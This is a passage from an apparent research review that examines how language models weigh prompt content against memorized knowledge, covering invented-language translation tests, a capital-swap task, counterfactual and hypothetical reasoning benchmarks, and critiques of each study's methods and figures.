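Using an invented language doesn't automatically solve this. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 existing invented languages, from Esperanto to Klingon. When translating into English, open models averaged 35.2 chrF++ for languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones and 14.5 for those with made-up vocabulary. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped more with the made-up vocabularies. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained an average of 9.8 points on these and 5.1 on the borrowed ones. This is what one would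 expect if models read a language like Interlingua partly by using their knowledge of Spanish and Italian, although lower starting scores also leave more room for improvement.

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (EMNLP 2025), Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot made new languages by enciphering French and Latin. Their cipher replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, and each of the 1,400 test items has its own key. The words become unrecognisable, but the grammar stays regular. In some items they also reversed the order of the letters, which turns suffixes into prefixes.

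In one example, the model has to translate "the large horses". The dictionary entries in the prompt give "jeugzorc" for "horse" and "harwde" for "large". The regular plural would be "jeugzorcçà", but the grammar excerpt gives a different plural rule for nouns with this ending, so the correct form is "jeugzorvàt". This is an enciphered version of the French rule that makes the plural of "cheval" "chevaux" rather than "chevals".

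Each item has three versions. The first contains only the dictionary entries, so any success must come from guessing or from latent knowledge of the language. The second adds the translated examples from the relevant part of the grammar book. The third adds the grammar text itself, including those examples, so any improvement over the second version must come from the explanations.

The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini gave the correct translation, in percent, when it could write out its reasoning first.

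| Task | Dictionary | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and grammar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 |
| Plural masculine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Plural feminine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| All 14 tasks, into the new language | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| All 14 tasks, into English | 2.4 | 22.8 | 32.4 |

The explanations raised accuracy on plural nouns from 15 to 66 percent, which is direct evidence that a model can apply a rule it has only read about. But the model does much worse when it has to combine rules. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine, so a feminine plural requires two changes to the adjective instead of one, and accuracy falls from 31 percent with one change to 3 percent with two.

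The zeros in the dictionary column are weaker evidence against latent knowledge than they look, because even a perfect reader couldn't guess an enciphered plural ending from those entries. The low scores with examples are more convincing, because the model could have used the examples to crack the cipher and then used its French, but it evidently didn't. Knowing French may still have helped it follow the explanations, since the cipher disguises the words but not the kinds of rules they follow.

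Marmonier and colleagues then trained the model further on about 5,000 items based on French, most of them with worked reasoning and each with a fresh cipher. Accuracy in translating into the new languages rose from 9.5 to 62.9 percent when the prompt included the grammar text, but fell from 1.8 to 1.4 percent when it gave only examples. The model had become much better at using explanations but no better at working out ciphers from examples. On languages based on Latin, which this training left out, it still scored no more than 3 percent on any task, so its skill at applying rules of the French type did not carry over to a different kind of grammar.

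### Formal languages defined by a grammar

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, removed the examples altogether. Their prompts contain a sentence and a formal grammar that defines two invented languages at once. Each rule has a left half for the first language and a right half for the second. Here is a much shortened version of one of their grammars, in which S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and V a verb:

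```
S  → ⟨ NP VP , VP NP ⟩
VP → ⟨ V NP , NP V ⟩
NP → ⟨ sirlob , zatpuj ⟩
NP → ⟨ livhuj , vacfaq ⟩
V  → ⟨ rofxew , tuvrol ⟩
```

To translate "sirlob rofxew livhuj", we first use the left halves to find its structure. "Rofxew" is a verb and "livhuj" is the noun phrase after it, so the two form a verb phrase. "Sirlob" is the noun phrase before that verb phrase, and together they form the sentence.

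Now we rebuild the sentence using the right-hand half of each rule. The first rule puts the verb phrase before the subject, and the second puts the object before the verb, so the new order is object, verb, subject. Replacing each word with its translation gives "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj".

A model that only translated the words, without changing their order, would write "zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq". All the words are right, but if the original meant "Anna sees Ben", this translation means "Ben sees Anna".

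In this test, unlike the German word test, the prompt contains everything the model needs and the training data contains none of the vocabulary, so a wrong answer means the model failed to use the prompt. There is also normally only one correct translation, so scoring can require an exact match.

Petty and colleagues first varied the size of the grammar. The target language put its verbs last, and accuracy was as follows, in percent.

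| Number of rules | 57 | 117 | 837 | 4,037 | 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5 | 94.6 | 57.5 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the rules added in the larger grammars appear to be vocabulary entries, and a few thousand entries is still a modest vocabulary for a human language. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well perform better on long grammars.

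Longer sentences were harder too. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over the grammar sizes, fell from 95 percent on sentences of about five words to 73 percent on those of about 36. The drop may only reflect the number of words, since a model that gets each word wrong about 1 percent of the time would fall from 95 to about 71 percent.

### Differences between the two languages

Petty and colleagues report that changing the word order has a negligible effect, and their detailed results support this for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5 nano. With 46 rules, GPT-5 scored between 96 and 100 percent whether the target language kept the source's word order, put the verb last or reversed the order entirely. GPT-5 nano scored 89 percent when the order stayed the same, 12 percent when the verb moved to the end and 8 percent when the order was reversed. In the reversed case it still produced exactly the right set of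 words 80 percent of the time. The small model could look up words in the prompt, but it mostly failed to follow the rules for arranging them.

Verb endings that agree with the subject seemed to cause much more trouble. With the smallest grammars, GPT-5 scored 99.6 percent when neither language had these endings and 40 to 45 percent when one or both did. Petty and colleagues conclude that agreement makes translation harder, especially into a language that has it.

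This effect may be smaller than the scores suggest. GPT-5 mini, which is much weaker on large grammars, got exactly the same scores as GPT-5 on the four smallest grammars whenever only one of the languages had agreement. Two models of different ability are unlikely to match so closely by chance. Some of these items may have expected answers that no model could work out from the prompt. If so, the low scores are partly due to the test.

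The script of the target language mattered mainly with larger grammars. With 46 rules, GPT-5 scored at least 98 percent in the Latin, Cyrillic and Hebrew alphabets. With 8,026 rules, it scored 21 percent in Latin script and about 15 percent in the other two. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, it scored zero at every grammar size. Petty and colleagues think that models struggle to write character sequences that were rare in training. That is plausible, but the scoring could also have contributed, because computers can store the same Hebrew letter and marks in more than one order, and an exact-match score would count these as different unless it corrected for that.

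### The errors that remain

When GPT-5 can't rely on recall, most of its errors are failures to look up a word correctly. It often chooses a target-language word with the wrong meaning, as if it had translated "cat" with the French word for "dog". It also copies source words without translating them, or leaves words out. When the source and target languages use different scripts, it sometimes invents words or inserts characters from a third alphabet. Occasionally an English word, in one case "the", appears in the middle of a sentence in the invented language, probably carried over directly from training.

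Partial-credit scores hide many of these errors. With 4,037 rules, GPT-5 mini translated only 8.3 percent of sentences correctly but scored 65 out of 100 on chrF++. That is higher than any of the Kalamang scores. The tests aren't strictly comparable, because a Kalamang sentence can have several good translations and the reference contains only one. A Kalamang score in the fifties therefore shows that a model found many of the right words in its prompt, but not how many of its sentences a Kalamang speaker would accept.

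## Swapping the capitals of two countries

The capital swap designed by Niu and colleagues makes the prompt conflict with a fact the model learned in training. An invented language creates no such conflict because the model has learned no translation for it. The prompt supposes that Canada and Germany switch capitals, then continues "Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is". The in-context answer is "Ottawa" and the memorized answer is "Berlin".

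When a prompt states a false capital, the model can follow it by copying a word. Here the word "Ottawa" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to recall that Ottawa is Canada's capital and assign it to Germany instead. Niu and colleagues argue that this takes strong generalization and that the resulting statement should be surprising to the model. The prompt contains no demonstrations, only the supposition and half of its result.

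### From Canada to Ottawa

A person would probably solve the problem in these steps:

1. Understand from "switch" that each country gets the other's capital.
2. See that the question is about Germany, and find the other country in the pair, Canada.
3. Recall Canada's real capital, even though the prompt has just given Canada a different one.
4. Answer "Ottawa", although "Berlin" is the usual way to finish a sentence about Germany's capital.

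The words "Canada's capital is Berlin" help a language model with step 1 by confirming how the exchange works. But they also contradict the fact that the model needs in step 3, and they put "Berlin" straight after "capital is", where an induction head can copy it.

The example printed in the paper also misspells "switch" as "swtich". If the test prompts contain the same mistake, it makes step 1 harder, especially for a small model.

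### Late and unstable results

Niu and colleagues report results on the swap only for the Pythia models, and they plot accuracy over the course of training without giving a table. The models learn the swap much later than copying, and their accuracy on it then fluctuates far more than their accuracy on translation. The published curve is a running average over five checkpoints, so the individual scores probably vary even more.

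The choice of prompts could explain only small variations in accuracy. If the test's 1,000 prompts were independent, an accuracy near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But they aren't fully independent. As few as 33 countries can form more than 1,000 ordered pairs, so a change in how the model handles one country could affect dozens of prompts.

Niu and colleagues say the fluctuation is to be expected because the swap requires more reasoning. The model has to combine facts and also override what it has memorized in favour of text that contradicts it. They did not test this explanation. It is a reasonable account of why models learn the task late, but it doesn't explain why a model that has learned the task should get worse again a few thousand steps later.

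Alternatively, the scores of the two capitals may stay close together for much of training. A wrong translation could be any of many words, but in the swap the main competing answer is always the memorized capital, which is also the one in the prompt. A slight change in the model's general tendency to repeat words could therefore affect most of the prompts at once. Suppose the correct capital's log probability minus the memorized capital's, such as log P(Ottawa) − log P(Berlin), follows a bell curve across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If the average rises from −0.5 to +0.5, the share of prompts on which the model prefers the correct capital rises from 31 to 69 percent. On a graph of accuracy, this shift would look like a new ability, and the reverse shift would look like the loss of one. Plotting log probabilities for the swap, as Niu and colleagues did for copying, would show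 whether this happens.

The fluctuations might also be peculiar to these training runs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) points out that Pythia models of all sizes saw the same data in the same order, so a stretch of unusual text could affect all of them at the same step. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty training runs and found that performance on its test tasks rose consistently across model sizes and random seeds. Running the swap on those models would show whether the fluctuations recur, if the models are large enough to do the task.

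The late start may have more to do with models not yet knowing the capitals than with being unable to override them. Li and colleagues tracked the accuracy of Pythia models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and found that it rose suddenly and fairly late in training. Capitals are easier than most trivia, so models may learn them sooner, but a model can't reliably answer "Ottawa" until it has learned that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Checking which capitals the model knows at each checkpoint would distinguish between the two explanations.

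### What wrong and right answers show

The answer "Berlin" doesn't prove that memory outweighed the prompt, because a copying mechanism would also repeat that word. In an invented example, the stored fact adds 3 to the score of "Berlin", copying adds another 2, and the supposition adds 4 to the score of "Ottawa". The model answers "Berlin", by 5 to 4. Without copying, it would have answered "Ottawa", by 4 to 3, because the supposition had a stronger effect than the stored fact.

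A model may also fail because it hasn't learned Canada's capital. If it answers "Toronto", it has probably applied the swap but lacks the fact, which is a different error from answering "Berlin". Niu and colleagues don't break down the errors or list the countries they used. The larger Pythia models recalled most capitals in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, so missing knowledge probably explains only a minority of their errors at the end of training. It could explain many more errors in smaller models and at early checkpoints.

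Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model could give one without using the word "switch". The prompt names two countries, which makes both of their capitals likely, and one capital has already appeared, so the model could succeed by naming the other.

Some components of language models could produce this behaviour. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared in the prompt. It also reports weaker examples in Pythia. In the swap, such a head would lower the score of "Berlin" while an induction head raised it. If the relative strength of the two heads changes during training, accuracy could fluctuate even though the model's ability to interpret the supposition stays the same.

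A model that succeeded in this way would still have overridden the memorized answer, since it learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital and outputs something else. But its success would not be evidence that it can infer what follows from a supposition.

### Prompts that would separate the explanations

Small changes to the prompt would help show which explanation is right. The first row of the table is the original task, and the others are possible controls.

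| Supposition | Prompt continues | Correct | Memorized | Can be copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany switch capitals | Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is | Ottawa | Berlin | Berlin |
| Canada and Germany switch capitals | Germany's capital is | Ottawa | Berlin | none |
| Canada shares Germany's capital | Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
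| Canada takes Germany's capital, Germany takes Japan's and Japan takes Canada's | Canada's capital is Berlin and Japan's capital is | Ottawa | Tokyo | Berlin |

If the prompt leaves out "Canada's capital is Berlin", the model can't copy "Berlin" and can get that answer only from its weights. If accuracy rises, copying was part of the problem. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the shorter prompt also does less to show what "switch" means.

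The version with a shared capital tests whether the model uses the supposition. It's too easy on its own, since a model can get the correct answer from memory or by copying. But a model that always names the unmentioned capital will answer "Ottawa" here too, which is wrong. Only a model that distinguishes sharing a capital from switching capitals can get both versions right.

The three-country exchange is the most informative because the correct, memorized and copied answers are all different. Avoiding repetition also isn't enough to pick out "Ottawa", since "Tokyo" hasn't been mentioned yet either. But the exchange is harder than the ordinary swap, so a small model might fail it even if it solved the swap in the intended way.

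### Counting directions in the residual stream

Niu and colleagues also looked for changes inside the largest Pythia model that might accompany its progress on the six tasks. They started from the model's last step, in which it multiplies the final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.

They split this matrix by singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a matrix into independent parts. For Pythia-12B it gives 5,120 directions in the residual stream, all at right angles to each other. The score of a token t is then a sum over these directions:

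score(t) = Σᵢ (vᵢ · x) × sᵢ × uₜᵢ

Here x is the final vector, and vᵢ · x measures how far x points along direction i. The number sᵢ is the overall strength of that direction, and uₜᵢ is its weight for token t. Each term is the amount that one direction adds to or subtracts from the token's score.

The formula printed in the paper has only the first factor, vᵢ · x. That can't be a direction's contribution to the right answer's score, because it's the same for every token. Suppose vᵢ · x is 2 for some direction, and sᵢ × uₜᵢ is 0.5 for "Ottawa" and −0.1 for "Berlin". The direction adds 1 to the score of "Ottawa" and subtracts 0.2 from the score of "Berlin", but the printed formula gives 2 for both. The authors describe the result as the answer token's score, so they may simply have left out the other factors.

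For each task and checkpoint, they averaged each direction's contribution over 1,000 prompts, then recorded the largest average and the number of directions above 0.2. The largest average peaked near step 1,000 and then declined, quickly at first. The number of directions above 0.2 peaked near step 20,000, then fell slowly and levelled off above zero. Each curve had roughly the same shape on all six tasks, even though accuracy developed very differently on copying, translation and the swap.

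Niu and colleagues don't think it is a coincidence that the gap in copying accuracy between common and rare tokens was also widest near step 1,000, around the time of these peaks. When the count of directions peaked, the correlation between copying accuracy and token frequency was at the end of its decline, not at a peak as they say, so it is much weaker evidence of a connection than the accuracy gap.

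The swap results make it hard to treat either measure as a sign of ability. The best direction is strongest near step 1,000, when the model has just begun to copy and is still far from able to do the swap. The count begins to fall after step 20,000, while translation is still improving.

A single direction cannot perform any of these tasks, although Niu and colleagues say that some directions can do so "to a nontrivial extent". Direction i alone gives each token t a score of (vᵢ · x) × sᵢ × uₜᵢ, and only the first factor depends on the prompt. The same token ranks first whenever that factor is positive, and a negative factor reverses the order, so one direction can put only two tokens in first place across all prompts. The swap needs a different answer for each country. The analysis finds directions that raise the right answer's score on average, but some of them may also raise the score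 of "Berlin", or of place names in general, which wouldn't help the model choose between them.

The fixed threshold is also a problem because the overall size of the scores can change during training. If four directions contribute 0.3, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, only one is above 0.2. Doubling all four contributions puts them all above the threshold, even though each direction's share of the total stays the same.

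### Changes that affect ordinary text too

The peaks may reflect training in general. Li and colleagues gave Pythia and OLMo models ordinary web text and measured how many directions their internal vectors effectively used. Early in training the vectors collapsed onto a few dominant directions, then spread over many more, and later contracted again. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes a similar early compression and expansion in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

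Several other changes happen around step 1,000. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports that the dimensionality of Pythia's representations changes sharply at about this step in models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tested whether models prefer the right form of a word, and found that Pythia's progress levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens. Step 1,000 falls within that range, at about 2 billion tokens.

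These papers use different measures, so they don't prove that the direction counts have the same cause, but they do show that a control is needed. Niu and colleagues could run their analysis on ordinary sentences, using the actual next word as the right answer. If the same two peaks appeared, the peaks would not be specific to in-context learning. Running the analysis for "Berlin" in the swap prompts would show whether the directions favour the correct answer over its rival.

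The counts also don't show that the model relies on the directions they pick out. To test that, researchers would have to remove the directions and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues did this with a different set, the directions along which the model's vectors vary most. The top ten were not necessary for answering multiple-choice science questions, since removing them lowered the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy only from 89.6 to 89.3 percent. They were not sufficient either, since keeping only those ten lowered accuracy to 20.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

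Finally, Niu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use a common set of directions across tasks. The maxima and counts can't show this, because two tasks could each have 50 strong directions without sharing any of them. Comparing which directions are strong on each task would settle the question.

### Between memorization and a symbolic algorithm

Niu and colleagues base their conclusion that in-context learning is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm mainly on the random-token tasks. By memorization they mean that the training text contained the prompt together with its answer, or other text with similar word statistics. Copying random tokens is good evidence against memorization, but swapping capitals is weaker evidence. Texts that name one capital after another are common, and a model might succeed at the swap by continuing one of those, even though few people can have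 written about Canada and Germany exchanging capitals.

The case against a symbolic algorithm is weaker. It rests on the models' lower scores with rare tokens and harder versions of a task, but a model could follow a general procedure and carry out some steps unreliably. People make more mistakes when they multiply longer numbers, even though they use the same method.

The procedure for the swap would be to find the other country and look up its capital. Researchers could test whether the model does this by running a prompt in which Japan and Germany switch capitals, then inserting some of the model's internal vectors from that run into the Canada prompt. If the answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Tokyo", the model would have to be representing the other country separately from its capital. Researchers would learn more about the procedure from this kind of transfer, which Feucht and colleagues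 used to study translation, than from accuracy.

Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* argues that it meets the mathematical definition, even though the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt rather than explicitly encoding what it observes. This is compatible with the view of Niu and colleagues, who say what in-context learning is not but leave open how it works.

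They also conclude that in-context learning develops gradually and predictably, and treat this as evidence against the worry that harmful abilities could appear without warning. The swap is poor support for that conclusion. They fitted their scaling law to translation, and the swap, the only one of the six tasks that tests whether a prompt can override training, fluctuates the most.

### The conjectured upper bound

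Niu and colleagues conjecture that a model's general ability has a theoretical upper bound that learning from the prompt can't exceed. Some such bound must exist, since a model with fixed weights and a limited prompt length can't compute everything. The conjecture only matters if the bound is low enough to affect what models do in practice, and the paper doesn't derive a bound or propose a way to measure one.

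Niu and colleagues infer that further scaling is unlikely to remove some weaknesses, mainly because these persisted as the Pythia models got larger and trained for longer. But by current standards, even the largest of these models is small and trained on very little text. The paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller but newer model trained on far more text, suggest that at least some of these weaknesses can be reduced.

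| Task | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying with ten random tokens inserted in the pattern | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Picking the second of four words | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Labelling a list, ten distractors | 66.9 | 71.8 |

The scores, which are percentages, improve a lot on the first two tasks and a little on the third. The Llama models still copied common tokens better than rare ones, so training text still matters. But a plateau within the Pythia family isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

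The swap also required the model to answer in a single token, without reasoning first. A model that writes out its reasoning can first state that Canada's capital is Ottawa, then copy "Ottawa" from its context into the answer. Today's leading models can do the swap easily. A limit on what Pythia can work out before its next token therefore doesn't restrict what a model can learn from its prompt when it has room to reason.

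## Reasoning from false premises and invented facts

The answer to "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" is "Italy". To give that answer, a model has to set aside one stored fact, that Paris is in France, and still use another, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) call these two requirements contextual override and selective retrieval in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*

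The capital swap has the same two requirements, but here the prompt contains the correct answer. A model could therefore repeat a country it has just read without retrieving anything about the tower. Two variations in the same paper guard against this. If the premise instead moves New York to Canada, the tower is unaffected and the answer is still France. If the premise puts Paris in Spain and the question is which language people speak there, the expected answer is "Spanish", which the model can't copy from the prompt.

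### Questions about cause and effect

Yamin and colleagues tested commercial models on a related task. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about a further effect, so guessing would score 50 percent. They used four kinds of premise.

| Premise | Example | Question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100 |
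| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75 |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does it help cacti grow? | about 50 |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? | high |

These scores are for GPT-4o, with and without written reasoning, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations. Its accuracy rose to about 90 percent on prompts with new information but improved only marginally on prompts with contradictory premises.

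The low score on contradictory premises is weaker evidence of a failed override than it looks. A model that answers "no" to the cactus question may have rejected the premise, or it may have accepted that rain expands deserts but reasonably doubted that a larger desert means more cacti. Asking about deserts and cacti without the premise about rain would help distinguish these explanations. The Eiffel Tower question has less of this problem because hardly anyone disputes which city the tower is in.

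### Teaching small models to use a premise selectively

Yamin and colleagues suspected that post-training had made the commercial models less likely to depart from facts. To study the problem without post-training, they trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial world in which each entity and relation is a single token. The models learned single facts, equivalent to "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France", and some two-step facts, equivalent to "the Eiffel Tower is in France". Training continued until the models could also infer two-step facts that were not in the training data.

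The researchers then fine-tuned these models on counterfactual questions. The premise changed the first step in a third of the questions, changed the second step in another third, as in the Eiffel Tower question, and was irrelevant in the rest. The models first learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. That is always the right answer when the premise changes the second step, so they did well on those questions. With more training, they got worse at those and better at questions where the premise changed the first step. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant.

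Fine-tuning on a new format did not cause this, since the same kind of model reached 100 percent accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned it to write out the steps behind ordinary two-step facts. These models could also learn the counterfactual task. When training included counterfactual questions from the beginning, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the hardest of the three types, and it reached that level sooner if a special token marked the questions as counterfactual.

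According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning on counterfactuals often degrades stored knowledge. The failures with irrelevant premises don't establish this, because a model can copy "Canada" from the premise while still storing the Eiffel Tower's real location. Testing the fine-tuned models on the same questions without a premise would show whether they had lost the facts.

The small models relied too much on the prompt, while the commercial models relied too much on memory. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training for factual accuracy. That's plausible, but the two sets of models also differed in size, training data and task.

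### Statements with "might" and "if"

To answer the Eiffel Tower question, the model has to accept a hypothetical premise. When a passage contains a hypothetical sentence and the question is about what is actually true, the model has to avoid treating the premise as fact. For example, it shouldn't conclude from "If Paris were in Italy, its signs would be in Italian" that Paris is in Italy.

*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all now old models. The researchers took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and put a one-sentence text before each. The text gave the true answer, women's rights, in one version and a false answer, immigrants' rights, in another. A third version was about the Zogloxians, an invented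 people that the models could have learned nothing about in training.

They then rewrote each sentence so that it no longer asserted the answer. "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" leaves open what the Zogloxians fought for, so the model should reply "None". Other versions negated the statement, called it unlikely, or put it in either half of an "if … would" sentence.

When the statements were plain, Llama 2 and Mixtral scored practically as well on false sentences as on true ones, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 with the other prompt, scored below 70 out of 100 on the false ones, mostly because they declined to answer. When the sentences used "might" or "if", every model's scores dropped sharply, even on the texts about the Zogloxians. A manual check of ChatGPT's errors on the invented texts found that about 95 percent came from treating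 a negated or hypothetical statement as a plain one.

Stored facts also affected how the models handled hypothetical sentences, including the models that had performed well on plain contradictions. All the models made the most mistakes with hypothetical sentences when the answer in the sentence was true. Given "Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights", they tended to accept the answer because it matched a stored fact. When the answer was false, most of them declined to answer more often. Declining counted as correct, although the conflict with stored facts probably caused it more than the word "might" did.

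Models also sometimes answered from memory. After reading that the Deutsche Mark may be Germany's currency now, one answered "Euro". Such answers made up 22 percent of the errors on false sentences, and they were most common after negated sentences, not hypothetical ones. So for most of these models, stored knowledge affected whether they accepted the sentence in the prompt more than it supplied a different answer. Llama 2 was the exception and answered from memory more often.

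The answer format made the test stricter than ordinary reading. The models had to answer with words from the text or "None", so they couldn't reply "possibly women's rights", which most people would accept. Telling the models to ignore their own knowledge helped, and asking them afterwards whether the text supported the answer helped most of them further. Neither method removed the gap in results between hypothetical and plain statements.

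The evidence on newer models is indirect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of the five models it tested usually followed a prompt that plainly contradicted what they had learned in training. The closest evidence on hypothetical wording comes from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026), which presented 3,462 false claims in 19 forms to 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A model counted as persuaded only if it then both rejected the true answer and accepted the false one.

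Claims with "might be" were among the least persuasive, and so were counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive. These models evidently respond to whether a claim is asserted or only raised as a possibility. But all the claims contradict well-documented facts, so a model that answered from what it learned in training would also get the hypothetical cases right. A test with invented facts, like those about the Zogloxians, would show whether the models interpret the wording correctly.

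Models still show a related confusion in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), where a user states a belief and the model has to confirm that the user holds it. When the belief was false, models often judged whether it was true instead. Adding one instruction raised accuracy, which suggests that they had misunderstood the task but could set the fact aside.

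### Chains of reasoning

Stored facts can also interfere with longer arguments. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on problems from six collections and told them to reason only from the premises. The models averaged 72 percent accuracy when the conclusion agreed with real-world facts and 58 percent when it conflicted with them.

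The researchers wrote one of the six collections themselves, using categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half of its statements reverse the true order, as in "All cats are Siamese." Adding steps to the argument did not widen the gap on these problems. The form of the argument mattered more. The gap was minimal for "if A then B; A; therefore B" but more than 30 percentage points for "A or B; not A; therefore B".

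Asking the models whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed halved the average gap across the collections to 7 points. As with stated beliefs, the models did better when the prompt separated what was true from the question they had to answer.

In *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), the model has to find a chain of false facts in a set of paragraphs. The questions come from MuSiQue, a collection in which each answer takes two to four steps. One question is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A language model could answer "Mike Medavoy" without reading the paragraphs, so a correct answer to the original question doesn't show that it followed them.

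Yun and colleagues had a language model replace the answer to each step of a question with an invented one and rewrite the paragraphs to match. In a question about a film, for instance, the film keeps its title, but a fictional company distributes it and a fictional person founded that company. They also added misleading paragraphs that create one false trail for each step, branching off at that step and leading to an answer of a similar type.

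They tested ten models on the full version and two of those models on each stage of the construction. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected wording.

| Text in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| Paragraphs with invented facts | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Invented facts and misleading paragraphs | 47.7 | 19.3 |
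| No text | 0 | 0 |

The 47.7 for Gemini is probably a mistake. The main results give 44.3 for the same test, and a breakdown by number of steps gives 44.9, 45.1 and 40.7. An average of those three can't be higher than 45.1, so if the breakdown is correct, 44.3 must be the right figure. If so, the misleading paragraphs lowered Gemini's score by about 6.6 points, roughly twice the drop calculated from the table.

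Yun and colleagues take the drop between the first two rows as a sign of how hard it is to override memorized facts. But the drop could also occur because Gemini answered some of the original questions partly from memory, which doesn't help when the answers are fictional. The last row doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that models can't guess the invented answers. It would be more informative to know how many of the original questions they can answer with no text, and how often they give the real answer after reading the invented one.

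Every model did worse on longer chains. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43.8 percent with two steps to 36.7 with three and 31.9 with four. Each extra step also adds another false trail, so it's unclear how much of this decline comes from the chain's length.

### Open-ended "what if" questions

Many counterfactual questions have no single right answer. If smartphones had never caught on, for example, people might have used other portable devices, or the mobile internet might have spread more slowly. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 220 such questions, collected from Quora, the Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and other sources. About half are on science and technology, a third on history and society, and the rest on both. Six models answered them in free text.

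GPT-5.4 then scored each answer in two ways. First, it broke the answer into a graph of claims and checked what share of the causal links the answer supported. Second, it rated the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale of 0 to 100.

GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. The other three models scored between 52 and 55. Under the marking instructions, the judge must reject any link that the answer leaves implicit and choose the lower of two ratings when in doubt, so these scores don't mean that a third or more of the answers were wrong. The ranking is more reliable than the absolute scores, since Claude Sonnet 5 produced the same order when it marked the answers.

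Wang and colleagues also examined the faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common fault in every model was a causal gap, in which a consequence doesn't follow from what comes before it. Drifting away from the premise was less common, affecting 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30 and 39 percent of the other models'. For example, an answer would drift if it had smartphones failing in 2007 and then mentioned people hailing taxis through an app. The paper doesn't give the number of weak answers, so the overall rate of drift can't be calculated.

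The same six models got 90 to 93 percent of the answers right on IfQA, an earlier collection of short questions with counterfactual premises. IfQA dates from 2023, so some of its answers may be in the models' training data. Even so, it's fair to conclude that leading models from 2026 can usually accept a false premise for one short answer. They have more trouble working out its consequences over several paragraphs, and much of that trouble is unrelated to stored facts.

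### The same articles with invented names and numbers

None of these experiments cleanly separates how much stored facts hurt performance when they conflict with the prompt from how much they help when they agree with it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit more directly by testing models on real articles and on invented versions with the same structure.

They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions for each, 1,200 in all. There are four types of question. Extractive questions have answers stated outright in the text. Arithmetic questions require a calculation, temporal questions require reasoning about dates or ages, and inference questions require other kinds of reasoning.

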